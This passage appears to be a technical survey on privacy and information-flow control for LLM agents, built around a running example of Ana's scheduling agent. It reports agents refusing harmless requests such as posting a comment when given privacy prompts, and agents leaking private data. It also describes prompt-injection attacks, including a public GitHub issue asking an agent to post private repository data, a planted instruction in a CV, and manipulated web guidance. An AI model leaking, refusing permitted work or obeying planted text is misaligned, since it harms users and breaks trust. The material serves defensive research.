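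If Ana's agent had read the hospital's letter earlier in the day, RTBAS could remove the letter before the agent wrote to Ben, and the letter's label would no longer matter. RTBAS could not remove the calendar, because the reply depends on it, so the reply would still have the label {Ana} and Ana would have to confirm it.

### Microsoft's first deployments

Microsoft (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes another experimental feature in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. When a developer turns it on, the agent keeps a context label and checks it before certain calls to GitHub.

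GitHub's tool server labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. The labels are meant to stop a known attack in which an outsider opens an issue in a public repository that asks the agent to post information from a private one. Once the agent has read both, its context is private and untrusted, and the policy stops it from posting in public. An agent that works only in public repositories, or only in private ones, can continue without asking for approval. However, all text in a private repository is labeled as trusted, even an attacker's message that an employee has pasted in.

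Microsoft also gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, contains sales figures, and another is from Marco, who is curious about them but isn't allowed to see them yet. A reply that draws on both emails has the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out. The labels come from the address lines here, which nobody had to write specially.

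Other tools need more work. Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels to existing tool servers. For each tool, a developer has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that computes their labels, and choose or write a policy. The gateway's sample policy for Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, allows any message from a trusted context and checks the readers only if the context is untrusted. This is the lenient combination of the two rules, which would let Ana's agent mention the hospital.

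Microsoft suggests cautious defaults for unlabeled tools. The system can assume that every argument may flow into the result, that results from the open web are untrusted, and that anything behind a login is private. These defaults replace a precise R(f) with a guess that is usually too broad, so they bring back some of the label creep that finer labels avoid. So far, the experiment in Copilot CLI covers only some of the tools on GitHub's own server and none on any other.

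## Judging disclosures by the norms of their context

No fixed list of readers is right in every case, because whether a person should receive a fact can depend on the purpose. A reader label for Ana's hospital visit that lists her doctor and leaves out Ben and her employer would usually be right. But her doctor may use the information to treat her, not to sell her life insurance, and her employer may hear about the visit when Ana asks for sick leave, but not in a report on last month's sales.

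*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed the theory of contextual integrity to explain why surveillance in public places can violate privacy. The original theory has two kinds of norm. Some govern which information fits a context, such as healthcare or friendship, and others govern how people may pass it on. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a physician who may tell other doctors a patient's symptoms to get help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name.

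*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) sets out a later version with a single kind of norm. A flow, meaning any passage of information from one party to another, respects privacy if it conforms to the legitimate norms of its context. A complete norm specifies five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality or a judge's warrant.

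### Ana's reply in five parameters

Here are the two sentences that Ana's agent might write to Ben.

| | "I am free on Tuesday 9:00–10:00, …" | "I have a hospital visit at 14:00." |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana, as a customer | Ana, as a customer |
| Recipient | Ben, as her supplier | Ben, as her supplier |
| Subject | Ana, as a customer | Ana, as a patient |
| Type | free and busy times | health |
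| Transmission principle | Ben asked, to arrange a meeting | nobody asked, and Ana did not consent |

Changing any row can change the verdict. If Ben were Ana's physiotherapist and had asked when she would be at the hospital, the second sentence would be proper. The subject matters too, although a reader label does not record whom the data is about. If the entry were about a colleague's operation, the subject would be the colleague, and Ana's permission alone would not settle whether Ben may know.

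Nissenbaum does not equate privacy with secrecy or with data minimization, the principle of using personal data only where a task needs it. On this view, Ana gives up no privacy when she sends Ben her free times, because that flow is appropriate. Contextual integrity therefore permits a message that strict noninterference would forbid, but applying it requires knowing the norms of the context.

The theory favors established norms at first, then evaluates them by the interests of the people affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the context. For example, patients who fear that their records will reach employers may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of healthcare. The same reasoning can justify overriding a patient's wishes, as when doctors report a contagious disease to public health officials. A specification based on contextual integrity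 therefore includes more than Ana's preferences.

### A norm in temporal logic

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expresses parts of the theory in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The logic describes a run as a sequence of states and actions, in which people hold roles and send each other messages.

Datta (2018), in *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, illustrates the approach with a rule from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), a US law on financial privacy. A financial institution that shares a consumer's personal information with an outside company must notify the consumer, either before or afterwards. In temporal logic, the rule looks roughly like this:

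```
always, for all p1, p2, q, m, t:
    send(p1, p2, m)  ∧  tagged(m, q, t)  ∧  t ∈ personal-information
  ∧ inrole(p1, institution)  ∧  inrole(p2, outside-company)  ∧  inrole(q, consumer)
  →  once notify(p1, q)  ∨  eventually notify(p1, q)
```

In the first line of conditions, p1 sends p2 a message m containing information of type t about q. The second line gives the roles of the sender, recipient and subject. The last line is the transmission principle, where "once" means at some time in the past and "eventually" means at some time in the future.

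A policy usually contains many norms. A positive norm permits a message if some condition holds, and a negative norm permits it only if some condition holds. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, combine them as

maysend(p₁, p₂, m) = (φ₁⁺ ∨ … ∨ φₙ⁺) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ … ∧ φₖ⁻),

so a message must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm. Under HIPAA, the US law on health privacy, a hospital may disclose health information for treatment, which is a positive norm. It generally needs the patient's authorization to disclose psychotherapy notes, which is a negative norm. Without that authorization it may not send the notes to another clinic, even for treatment.

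A single positive norm could permit Ana's agent to send her free times to a business contact who asks for them. The hospital sentence would then be disallowed because no positive norm covers it, so Ana would not need to list forbidden phrases.

Each norm concerns one run at a time, so a log is enough to check it, except for duties still outstanding. Those duties may later prove impossible to fulfil. Suppose a bank shares a consumer's data and plans to send the notice afterwards, but another rule forbids it to write to that consumer. Datta, Blocki and colleagues explain in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* that Barth and colleagues distinguish weak from strong compliance for this reason. The bank's disclosure complies weakly because it breaks no present requirement, but it does not comply strongly because no continuation of the run satisfies the whole policy.

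### Conditions that need a person's judgement

DeYoung and colleagues translated every part of HIPAA and GLBA that governs the transmission of information into a richer logic. The translation fills about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations. They estimated that a computer could enforce 12 of the 15 GLBA clauses and 47 of the 84 HIPAA clauses with little or no auditing of individual messages.

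The remaining clauses often depend on purposes or beliefs. For example, a hospital may tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects that a crime caused it. A log can show who told the police and when, but not what the hospital suspected. Datta and colleagues therefore let each condition be true, false or unknown. Their algorithm, reduce, checks as much of the policy as the log allows and returns a shorter policy containing only the unknown conditions. An auditor can settle some of these, and the algorithm can run again when the log has grown.

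The algorithm can also run before an action, on a log with the action added as if it had already happened. It then approves the action, rejects it, or returns the conditions that someone must check first. An agent could use it this way before sending an email.

The early work also had technical limits. The *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016) notes that Barth and colleagues specified norms in first-order logic, which can express rules about all people and all messages, but could enforce only norms in the less expressive propositional logic. *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2015) objects that their approach assumes explicit norms, well-known contexts and definite roles, which social networks lack. The email an assistant handles often lacks them too. Ben may be both Ana's friend and her supplier, and she may never have decided what she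 tells suppliers who are friends.

### Norms compared with reader labels

A lattice can express more than a list of readers. A developer could make each label a set of reader and purpose pairs, such as (doctor, treatment) and (employer, sick leave), and combine labels by intersection as before. The application would then have to determine the purpose of each message, and that purpose is just as hard to verify with labels as with logic.

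Labels are less suited to rules about events, since a set of readers can't express a duty to notify someone next week. Rules about combining data are also hard to express as labels. In an example policy from Datta's talk, a company may use IP addresses to detect abuse but may not combine them with account information when it does so. If Denning's lattice lets each kind of data flow into the abuse detector separately, it must also let in their combination.

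Labels work better than norms when an agent derives new data, because the result automatically inherits the labels of its sources. A norm applies only if someone recognizes what type of information the result is. Suppose Ana's calendar contains the entries "Nothing to eat after midnight" and "Get a lift home". Neither mentions health, but together they suggest an operation. Nissenbaum discusses such inferences at length and asks whether the norms for the original data adequately cover what people can infer from it.

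The logic also depends on the sender correctly tagging each message with the types of information it contains, as Datta and colleagues assume. If Ana's agent writes "Let's talk by phone" because she will be at the hospital, an honest tag would be "meeting preference", and the message would pass. Norms that rely on tags can therefore miss the implicit flows that noninterference forbids.

### Do agents disclose only what a task needs?

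*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether web agents follow data minimization. Its 246 tasks take place on working copies of Reddit, the software platform GitLab and a shopping site. Each task comes with a conversation, email or note that contains the information the agent needs and sensitive information it doesn't need. In one task, the agent has to comment on a colleague's proposed code change, using a chat that also mentions someone's upcoming absence. Code checks the website's final state to see whether the agent completed the task, and GPT-4o checks every action for leaks.

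The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed and the percentage in which it leaked, first with its usual instructions and then with a prompt that explains data minimization and includes worked examples.

| | Completed | Leaked | Completed, privacy prompt | Leaked, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 36.2 | 41.5 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.1 | 45.9 | 32.1 | 17.9 |
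| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.0 | 25.2 | 42.3 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 33.3 | 11.8 | 29.7 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2 | 11.8 | 38.6 | 6.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0 | 9.8 | 30.9 | 6.5 |

These models date from 2024 and failed more than half of the tasks. An agent that gets stuck before it writes anything cannot leak, so these failures may partly explain the low leak rates. The prompt reduced leaks for every model, but agents also completed fewer tasks, mostly because they refused harmless requests such as posting a comment.

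Leaks were concentrated in tasks that require long text. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involve writing a Reddit post, but in only 1 of the 26 that involve adding a product to a wish list. Ana's agent writes emails, so it is in the riskier group.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models directly whether sharing each sensitive item was acceptable. GPT-4o scored 91.5% on these questions but avoided leaks in only 63.8% of the tasks. They conclude that questioning a model often overestimates how private it will be in practice, but their comparison seems to use the agents' completion scores instead of the privacy scores. With the privacy scores, the overestimate remains for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, nearly disappears for GPT-4 Turbo and becomes an underestimate for both Llama models.

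Agents that remember earlier conversations have more to leak. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models invented user profiles with over 100 attributes each, and tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. Each attribute can be essential for some tasks and inappropriate to reveal in others, so a model cannot do well by always keeping certain facts secret. Models revealed up to 69% of attributes inappropriately.

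Low violation rates on single tasks can also be misleading. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks rose from 1 to 40, and reached 25.1% when they ran each prompt five times. The model leaked different attributes across runs of the same prompt. Models told to protect privacy shared everything or nothing, instead of choosing what to share based on the task.

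*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, shows a similar tradeoff. In one test of a single agent, switching from no privacy protection to the strongest setting cut violations from 10.3% to 2.1%, but it also lowered completion from 86.1% to 74.1% and a separate usefulness score from 47.2% to 36.1%. Ana's agent might similarly keep the hospital visit private but leave out some of the times Ben needs.

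### Whose norms?

All of these scores depend on someone's judgment of what is inappropriate. In *AgentDAM*, human annotators listed the sensitive facts for each task and left out those the task requires. For example, a post about the user's religion may mention that religion. Such cases are fairly clear, and a benchmark made of clear cases cannot show how an agent should handle disputed ones.

There is some evidence that people think about disclosure as the theory describes. Nissenbaum cites two large studies she conducted with Kirsten Martin, in which people judged short descriptions of information practices. The participants were sensitive to all five parameters, and if a description left one out, people could interpret it differently. "May the agent mention a medical appointment?" is thus a poor survey question, because one person may imagine telling a friend and another a supplier. But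 people who consider the same five parameters may still reach different verdicts when all five are fixed.

*Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, 2016) proposes collecting people's expectations and translating them into rules that a computer can check, written in a simple logic language called Datalog. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) instead uses people's judgements as rewards for training the model. Annotators label what a response leaks and what it wrongly leaves out, and choose which response they prefer.

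Either method could give Ana's agent a sensible default, but she may not share the majority's norm. Nissenbaum also accepts that an established norm may simply suit the powerful. If most employees tell their managers why they need a day off, that may be because managers insist on it.

### A model's judgement against a fixed rule

A language model can apply norms to situations that no rule mentions, such as dealing with a supplier who is also a friend. Critics can reply that the model's judgement comes with no guarantee and that an attacker can persuade the model to change it. *GapLeak* (2026) found that web agents that lack some information for a task will take it from sources they can reach but are not authorized to use. Manipulated guidance on a website then gets them to disclose it. Instructions to use as little data as possible only partly reduced the leaks and lowered task success.

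Even without an attacker, harmless further training can make a model worse at distinguishing necessary disclosures from inappropriate ones, according to *Privacy Collapse* (2026). For example, a model trained to be more helpful may mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. So even if Ana tests her agent thoroughly, it could behave differently after an update.

A rigorous rule doesn't protect people if its content is wrong. *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017) describes software that turns contextual norms into Datalog rules and enforces them. It guarantees that a correct system allows exactly the flows that follow the norms it is given. If those norms permit calendar titles to go to suppliers, a correct system will let the hospital visit go to Ben. If they forbid all health information outside hospitals, Ana's agent cannot tell a restaurant about her nut allergy.

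The two objections are compatible, because fixed code is better at enforcing a decision and a model is often better at making one in an unfamiliar situation. A developer can therefore let a model propose the policy and have fixed code enforce it.

### Model-written policies with a fixed checker

AirGapAgent is a simple version of this design. As *GapLeak* describes it, one model filters the user's data for the task, and the agent can use only what passes the filter. Like the free_busy tool, the filter can keep titles away from the agent, but because it is a model, it can make errors in what it passes. When Zharmagambetov and colleagues had GPT-4o filter the data before each *AgentDAM* task, the results were unsatisfactory, and they preferred the privacy prompt even though it doesn't enforce anything.

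A more explicit policy would be easier to inspect. Before the agent opens Ben's email, a model could read Ana's request and write:

```
allow  sender = Ana,  recipient = Ben,  subject = Ana,
       type = free-busy,  principle = Ben asked for it
```

The application would refuse every other disclosure. It can use the address to check the recipient and the inbox to check Ben's request. The model writes the policy before it sees Ben's email, so nothing he plants in the email can widen the policy. If a condition depends on a purpose or a belief, the application can do what reduce does and return that condition to Ana.

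The model could still write "type = calendar entries" by mistake, which would let the titles through. One safeguard, based on how DeYoung and colleagues combine norms, is to let the model add only positive norms and have people write the negative ones. The checker requires every negative norm to hold, so the model cannot override a rule such as "no health information to suppliers without Ana's consent".

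The checker also needs a label for the type of information in each message. Microsoft has done this kind of labeling on a large scale for its Bing search engine. Datta describes a policy language, Legalease, and a tool called Grok that labels the data in Bing's programs using heuristics and developers' annotations. About 200 annotations were enough to label 60% of the items. A fixed checker then compares the labeled programs with the policy and reports possible violations. It can miss a violation if a label is wrong or missing.

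Ana's agent can avoid most of this uncertainty if the application builds the reply from labeled calendar fields. If the model writes the email freely, something has to recognize that "I'm seeing my surgeon at two" is health information. That would probably be another language model, so Ana would again depend on a model's judgement, though only for classifying the text.

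## Measuring influence through a language model

LLMbda and FIDES both give a model's reply the join of the labels of everything in its prompt. Any token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt can affect any later token, so no smaller label is safe unless someone can show which inputs affected the reply. But the rule is often too strict. Suppose Ben asks for the order number of Ana's last purchase, which is in one of his own emails. If the agent's context also contains Ana's calendar, the reply gets the label {Ana} and the application blocks it, even if the calendar didn't affect the answer.

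*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways to reduce this label creep. Researchers could replace yes-or-no labels with amounts, remove or alter inputs to see how the agent's behavior changes, or understand the model's internal mechanism well enough to track labels through it. The possible reduction depends on how many inputs are irrelevant. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined calls to language models in open-source programs and found that 12–14% of the inputs did not reach the output. The labels of the remaining inputs belong on the result.

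### Answering again from fewer documents

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method based on removing inputs. The model first answers from the full context. The system then picks a less restrictive label, such as {Ana, Ben}, and sets aside every document too private for that label, in this case the calendar. It calculates how likely the model would have been to give the same answer from the remaining documents. If the answer is still likely enough, the model answers again from those documents alone, and the system discards the first answer and returns the second with the label {Ana, Ben}.

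"Likely enough" means that

perplexity(answer | remaining documents) − perplexity(answer | all documents) ≤ λ,

where the perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens. Suppose this mean is 0.80 for the order number with the calendar and 0.75 without it. The perplexity rises from 1.25 to 1.33, which is within the λ of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used for agents. For Ana's list of free times, the mean might fall from 0.80 to 0.20. The perplexity would then rise from 1.25 to 5, so the list would keep the label {Ana}.

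The second answer's label is correct because the model wrote that answer without the calendar. If the system wrongly decides that the calendar was irrelevant, perhaps because an attacker misled it, the second answer may be worse, but it cannot contain a title from the calendar. Attribution alone lacks this protection because it would keep the first answer and drop the labels of inputs that seem unimportant. For example, the model might sign off with "Take care" instead of "Best wishes" because it has seen the hospital visit in the calendar. Removing the calendar would barely change the perplexity of the whole email, so attribution would drop the calendar's label from the first answer, and Ben could notice the hint.

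One implicit flow remains because the system uses the calendar to test whether it can do without the calendar. Ben gets a reply if the test succeeds and may get none if it fails. When the application knows the recipient in advance, it can skip the test and give the model only documents that Ben may read. The search is more useful when the recipient isn't known yet.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with two Llama 2 models, which are now old. In the first test, each question came with 14 documents of invented personal details. Each document had its own label, so there were 16,384 (2¹⁴) possible combinations of labels. The method found exactly the right labels for 86% of the questions. When the researchers asked the models which documents mattered, the smaller model was right for 2% of the questions and the larger for 13%.

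The second test used news articles. A less restrictive label was possible for 647 of 3,465 questions, and the method found it for 57% of these with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. In 23% of the cases where the smaller model's search relaxed a label, it had dropped a source that the original answer depended on, so attribution alone would have put the wrong label on those answers.

The third test included 20 agent conversations in which an untrusted search result was unnecessary. The method improved the label in 17 of them with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. The new answers were about as close to the reference answers as the old ones.

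The search needs few extra model calls when there are only two labels, such as trusted and untrusted, but the number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents when there are many different sets of readers. An attacker can add distracting text that prevents the system from improving the label, which blocks useful work but does not leak anything.

### Leakage in bits

If the calendar affects the reply, quantitative information flow measures how much the reply reveals, in bits. Suppose Ben knows that Ana's 14:00 entry has one of 1,024 titles, all equally likely. His uncertainty is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The plain reply reveals 0 bits about the title, a hint about which half of an alphabetical list contains it reveals 1 bit, and a reply that names it reveals all 10 bits.

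The standard measure is mutual information. For a secret X and a reply Y, it is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty before the reply and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty afterwards. Because this is an average, it can hide a rare but total leak. Compare two agents:

| | Average leak | Leak in the worst reply |
|---|---|---|
| Always hints at which half of the list | 1 bit | 1 bit |
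| Names the title in 1 reply out of 100, at random | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 bits | 10 bits |

A limit of half a bit on the average would reject the first agent and accept the second.

The average also looks small if the secret is rare. Suppose Ana has a hospital visit on one Tuesday in 1,000, and her agent mentions it to Ben every time and reveals nothing else. The mutual information is only about 0.011 bits, although the agent always leaks the one fact she wants to hide. A developer can cap even the worst case by limiting the number of possible answers, but this doesn't work when the model writes freely.

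### Geometric Information Flow

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual information to measure how strongly one part of a prompt affects the next token. Its method, Geometric Information Flow, considers small random noise in the text's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) rather than rewrites of the text, and bounds how much information the next token carries about that noise.

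Let u be a small change to the embeddings of a span of the prompt, such as the 14:00 title. The model turns the whole prompt into a list of numbers, called the final hidden state, and uses it to predict the next token. The Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which the hidden state changes with the span's embeddings, so u changes the hidden state by about Ju. Another matrix, W, converts the hidden state into a score for each possible token, so u changes the scores by about WJu.

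The scores determine the probabilities p of the possible tokens. The same change in scores can move these probabilities a lot or hardly at all, depending on p. The Fisher information matrix F = diag(p) − ppᵀ accounts for this. Štorek and colleagues combine the steps into

M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J.

The quantity ½uᵀMu then approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. This divergence is a standard measure of how easy it is to tell two distributions apart, so M shows which small changes to the title would noticeably change the next-token probabilities.

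Now let U be random noise with variance τ in every direction, and let Y be the next token. The main theorem is that

I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + o(τ) as τ → 0,

where the I on the right is the identity matrix and o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ.

The proof starts from the fact that the mutual information equals the average divergence between the noisy token probabilities and their overall mean. Replacing that mean, which is hard to compute, with the original p can only increase the average, so the result is an upper bound. For small noise, this bound is approximately (τ/2) tr M, where tr M is the sum of M's diagonal entries. That expression differs from the theorem's formula only by terms of order τ².

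For example, suppose the title's embedding is a single number and the model is choosing between "phone" and "office". If changing the embedding by u shifts the difference between the two words' scores by 2u, then M = 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "phone". At p = 0.5, M is 1, and with τ = 0.01 the bound is ½ log₂ 1.01, or about 0.007 bits.

### What "locally sound" covers

Štorek and colleagues call the bound locally sound because, as the noise shrinks, it can fall below the true flow by only a negligible amount. The proof, which they checked in Lean, assumes that the model behaves smoothly near the actual prompt.

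The theorem does not cover large changes to the prompt. Replacing "Hospital visit" with "Lunch" changes the embeddings by a large amount, so the theorem gives no bound on what Ben learns about which title Ana used. It also covers only one output token at a time, and the reply to Ben contains many tokens.

Bits in GIF therefore measure something different from bits in the calendar example. In one of the paper's examples, a CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the candidate. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to that instruction and 27 to the employer's hiring criteria. This shows that the instruction had more influence than the criteria, but a reader of the recommendation does not learn 82 bits about the CV.

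Computing M exactly is too slow for long runs, so the system estimates tr M by passing a few random vectors forward and backward through the model. Even with the setting that used the least compute, the estimated ranking of input tokens correlated with the exact ranking at 0.957.

### Detecting attacks and leaks

To test GIF, Štorek and colleagues ranked the tokens in each agent's prompt by their influence on its actions, then counted how many of the top 50 came from a planted instruction or from private data. The table shows how well this count separates runs in which the agent broke the policy from runs in which it did not, averaged over six open models. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

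| | AgentDojo (planted instructions) | MSB (planted instructions) | AgentDAM (private data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Simple gradient | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| RTBAS's attention method | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

GIF performed worst on private data, the case closest to Ana's. The simple gradient method, which uses only the score of the token the model chose, did almost as well as GIF throughout. The theorem gives GIF's number a precise meaning, but the full geometry adds little to detection here.

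A second experiment used GIF to select evidence for a judge, another model that decided whether to allow each action. The judge saw only the one to three most influential passages and performed between 0.97 and 1.22 times as well as when it read the whole run. With one passage, it used about a third as many tokens on the two benchmarks with planted instructions. This could make a model judge cheaper to run, but the decision still depends on that model's judgement.

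### Confident models and repeated text

GIF can miss an input when the model is sure of its answer. In the example with one number, if p is 0.999 instead of 0.5, M falls from 1 to about 0.004 and the bound becomes roughly 250 times smaller. A slight change to the title would hardly affect the reply, but replacing the title with "Lunch" might still change "phone" to "office". Xu and colleagues prove that signals of this kind can be arbitrarily close to zero even when an input determines the output. This does not contradict the theorem in *GIF*, which concerns only small changes.

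Such confidence is common. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens for about one in five of its outputs. On the most confident fifth of outputs from four models, GIF's next-token score separated used from unused inputs with separation scores of only 0.49 to 0.65. Summing GIF's score over 32 tokens raised the separation scores to between 0.63 and 0.75.

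Methods that remove one input at a time can miss an influence when the same information appears in more than one input. If the hospital visit appears in both Ana's calendar and a letter, removing either leaves the other, so neither seems to matter. In tests with two extra copies of a value, the accuracy of this method fell from 0.93–0.97 to 0.54–0.69. Permissive propagation avoids the resulting leak because it removes everything above the chosen label at once and then answers again.

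Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, uses attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens. They prove that if no attention leads from an input to the output, small changes to that input don't affect the output. In practice every input receives some attention, and they also prove that an input can still influence the output when its attention is very faint. Sightline therefore learns from labeled examples which attention patterns indicate that the model used an input, and sets its threshold so that, on average, it misses at most a chosen share of the real flows.

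At a target of 1%, Sightline removed 44–66% of the unnecessary flows, depending on the model, while GIF, summed over 32 tokens, removed 0.6–12%. On AgentDojo, with a 5% target, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, and an integrity policy still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. Flows were mostly classed as real or unnecessary by the majority verdict of three language models, but Sightline also detected all 476 flows that the researchers could prove by planting a unique value.

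### Thresholds and repeated questions

Each of these methods needs a threshold, and critics can object that no principle determines the right one. Siddiqui and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on their threshold, λ, and that the best value differed between datasets. In their method a bad threshold only makes the answers less useful, because the second answer keeps the label safe, but in a method that relies on attribution alone it lets secrets leak.

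Sightline's calibration partly addresses the problem of choosing an arbitrary score, because the developer chooses an error rate instead. But that rate holds only if new calls resemble the calibration data, and an attacker who designs text to escape detection breaks this assumption. Even when it holds, an average error rate of 1% means that Sightline misses about one in every 100 real flows.

Small leaks also add up. The agent that names Ana's title in 1 reply out of 100 leaks 0.1 bits per reply on average, but after 100 independent replies about the same entry, the chance that it has named the title at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An application could keep a running total of the leakage and stop at a limit. To do so, it would need a bound on what each reply reveals about the actual secret, which GIF does not provide. It would also have to include replies to different people in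 the same total if they might share what they learn.

The same problem affects proposals for soft labels, which record a degree of influence instead of a yes or no. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) uses five levels to describe how much of an input survives a model call. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each label. Under either scheme, an agent could send "hospital" one letter at a time and keep each message under the threshold, unless the system also adds up the pieces. Splitting a secret does not help an attacker when labels are ordinary, because every piece inherits the full label.

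Cai and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by using their scores to audit finished runs instead of blocking actions. Their tool, NeuroTaint, searches for passages with similar meaning and tests whether the agent would still have acted if a suspicious source had been neutral. On the researchers' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint achieved an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.52 for FIDES. F1 accounts for both missed flows and false alarms. Ana can use such an audit to find which source led to a leak, but the audit can't prevent the leak because it happens after Ben has received the email.

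### Closed models

GIF and Sightline need access to a model's internals, which companies that sell closed models do not provide. Both research groups suggest substituting a small open model. Štorek and colleagues used a model with 0.6 billion parameters to analyze runs of one 200 times as large, and the F1 score for detecting attacks changed by at most 0.7 points. When Xu and colleagues used one open model to read the calls of another, accuracy ranged from 4.2 points lower to 3.2 points higher than when each model read its own.

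These results suggest that substitutes can work well for detection, but the theorems then apply to the substitute, not the model that wrote the reply. Using a substitute weakens permissive propagation less. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a small model could often do the search about as well as a large one, and a mistake in the search cannot put calendar information into the second answer. The closed model only has to answer again from fewer documents, which users can have it do without access to its internals.

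## Declassification: who may release what

A model can look up an order number for Ben without seeing Ana's calendar, but it needs the calendar to work out her free times. Before the agent can send him those times, someone has to declassify them, which means deliberately lowering a confidentiality label so that the agent may release specified information. Strict noninterference forbids any such release, but most useful tasks need one. In practice, Ana's protection therefore depends on how good the rule for release is.

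In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort release rules by what a system may release, who controls the release, where in the system it may happen, and when. A full rule for Ana's calendar would specify all four.

| | Question | A possible answer for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| What | Which information may come out? | Free or busy for each slot, but no titles |
| Who | Who controls whether the release happens? | Ana, and not Ben |
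| Where | Which part of the system may do it? | Only the free_busy tool |
| When | After what event? | Only once Ben has accepted her order |

"Who" does not mean the recipient. Mantel and Reinhard (2007) explain it as the question of who can control whether a declassification occurs.

A rule that covers only one question can fail badly. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a policy that allows at most four digits of a credit card number to be released for logging with each purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits can get all 16 in four purchases by asking for different ones each time. Ana's rule has the same weakness if it releases one day's free times per email and Ben picks the day, because he could get her free times for the whole working week with five emails.

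### Delimited release

The best-known answer to "what" is delimited release, which Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, define by comparing two runs. The programmer marks certain expressions e₁, …, eₙ as escape hatches, whose values the program may release. Take any two starting states s and t that agree on everything Ben may already see. The program satisfies delimited release if

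e₁(s) = e₁(t), …, eₙ(s) = eₙ(t) implies that the results from s and t look the same to Ben,

whenever both runs end. If there are no escape hatches, this is ordinary noninterference.

For Ana, the escape hatches are the 16 free-or-busy marks for Tuesday. If two calendars have the same marks, the emails to Ben must be the same. A plain list of free times follows this rule, but the hospital sentence breaks it. An agent breaks the rule if it treats permission to release the marks as permission to release the titles.

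The marks can form 2¹⁶ patterns, so a deterministic agent that obeys the rule has at most 65,536 possible replies to a given email. However long the reply is, Ben learns at most log₂ 2¹⁶ = 16 bits about the calendar, and less if he could have guessed some of the marks. The same limit applies to a model that samples its words, if the probabilities of its replies depend only on the marks. Asking again about Tuesday does not raise the limit, because every reply depends on the same 16 marks.

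An escape hatch can be any expression, so it can also handle the "HOLD" entries that reads clauses and dependence contracts could not. Ana could declare one escape hatch for each slot i:

offer(i) = (slot i is free) or (its title is "HOLD").

The agent may now use the titles only to work out these 16 values. Replacing "Hospital visit" with "Lunch" changes none of those values, so it must not change the email.

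The definition also prevents laundering, in which a program uses a permitted release to carry out something else. Sabelfeld and Myers illustrate this with a program that may release the average of several salaries. If it first overwrites every salary with that of one employee, the "average" is that employee's salary. A similar program for Ana's calendar would be:

```
busy  := the first two letters of the 14:00 title, as 16 bits;
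reply := declassify(busy)
```

The program releases only the variable busy, as permitted, but seven such replies could spell out "Hospital visit". Delimited release rejects the program because the definition compares the marks in the starting states, before the program overwrites them. Sabelfeld and Myers give a type system that enforces the property by forbidding a program to declassify a variable it has changed. The type system also rejects some harmless programs, such as one that replaces a secret number with its parity (whether it is odd or even) and then releases the result.

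Delimited release restricts only what information is released, which has some odd consequences. Suppose Ana lets the agent release her titles in encrypted form. With a fixed key, two calendars that have the same encrypted titles also have the same titles, so the definition would let the agent send them unencrypted. Sabelfeld and Sands point out this problem for any escape hatch that someone could in principle reverse. They also show that the definition accepts a program that releases a permitted value without ever running its declassify instruction. If Ana relied on a log of calls to free_busy to see what Ben had learned, she could miss such a release.

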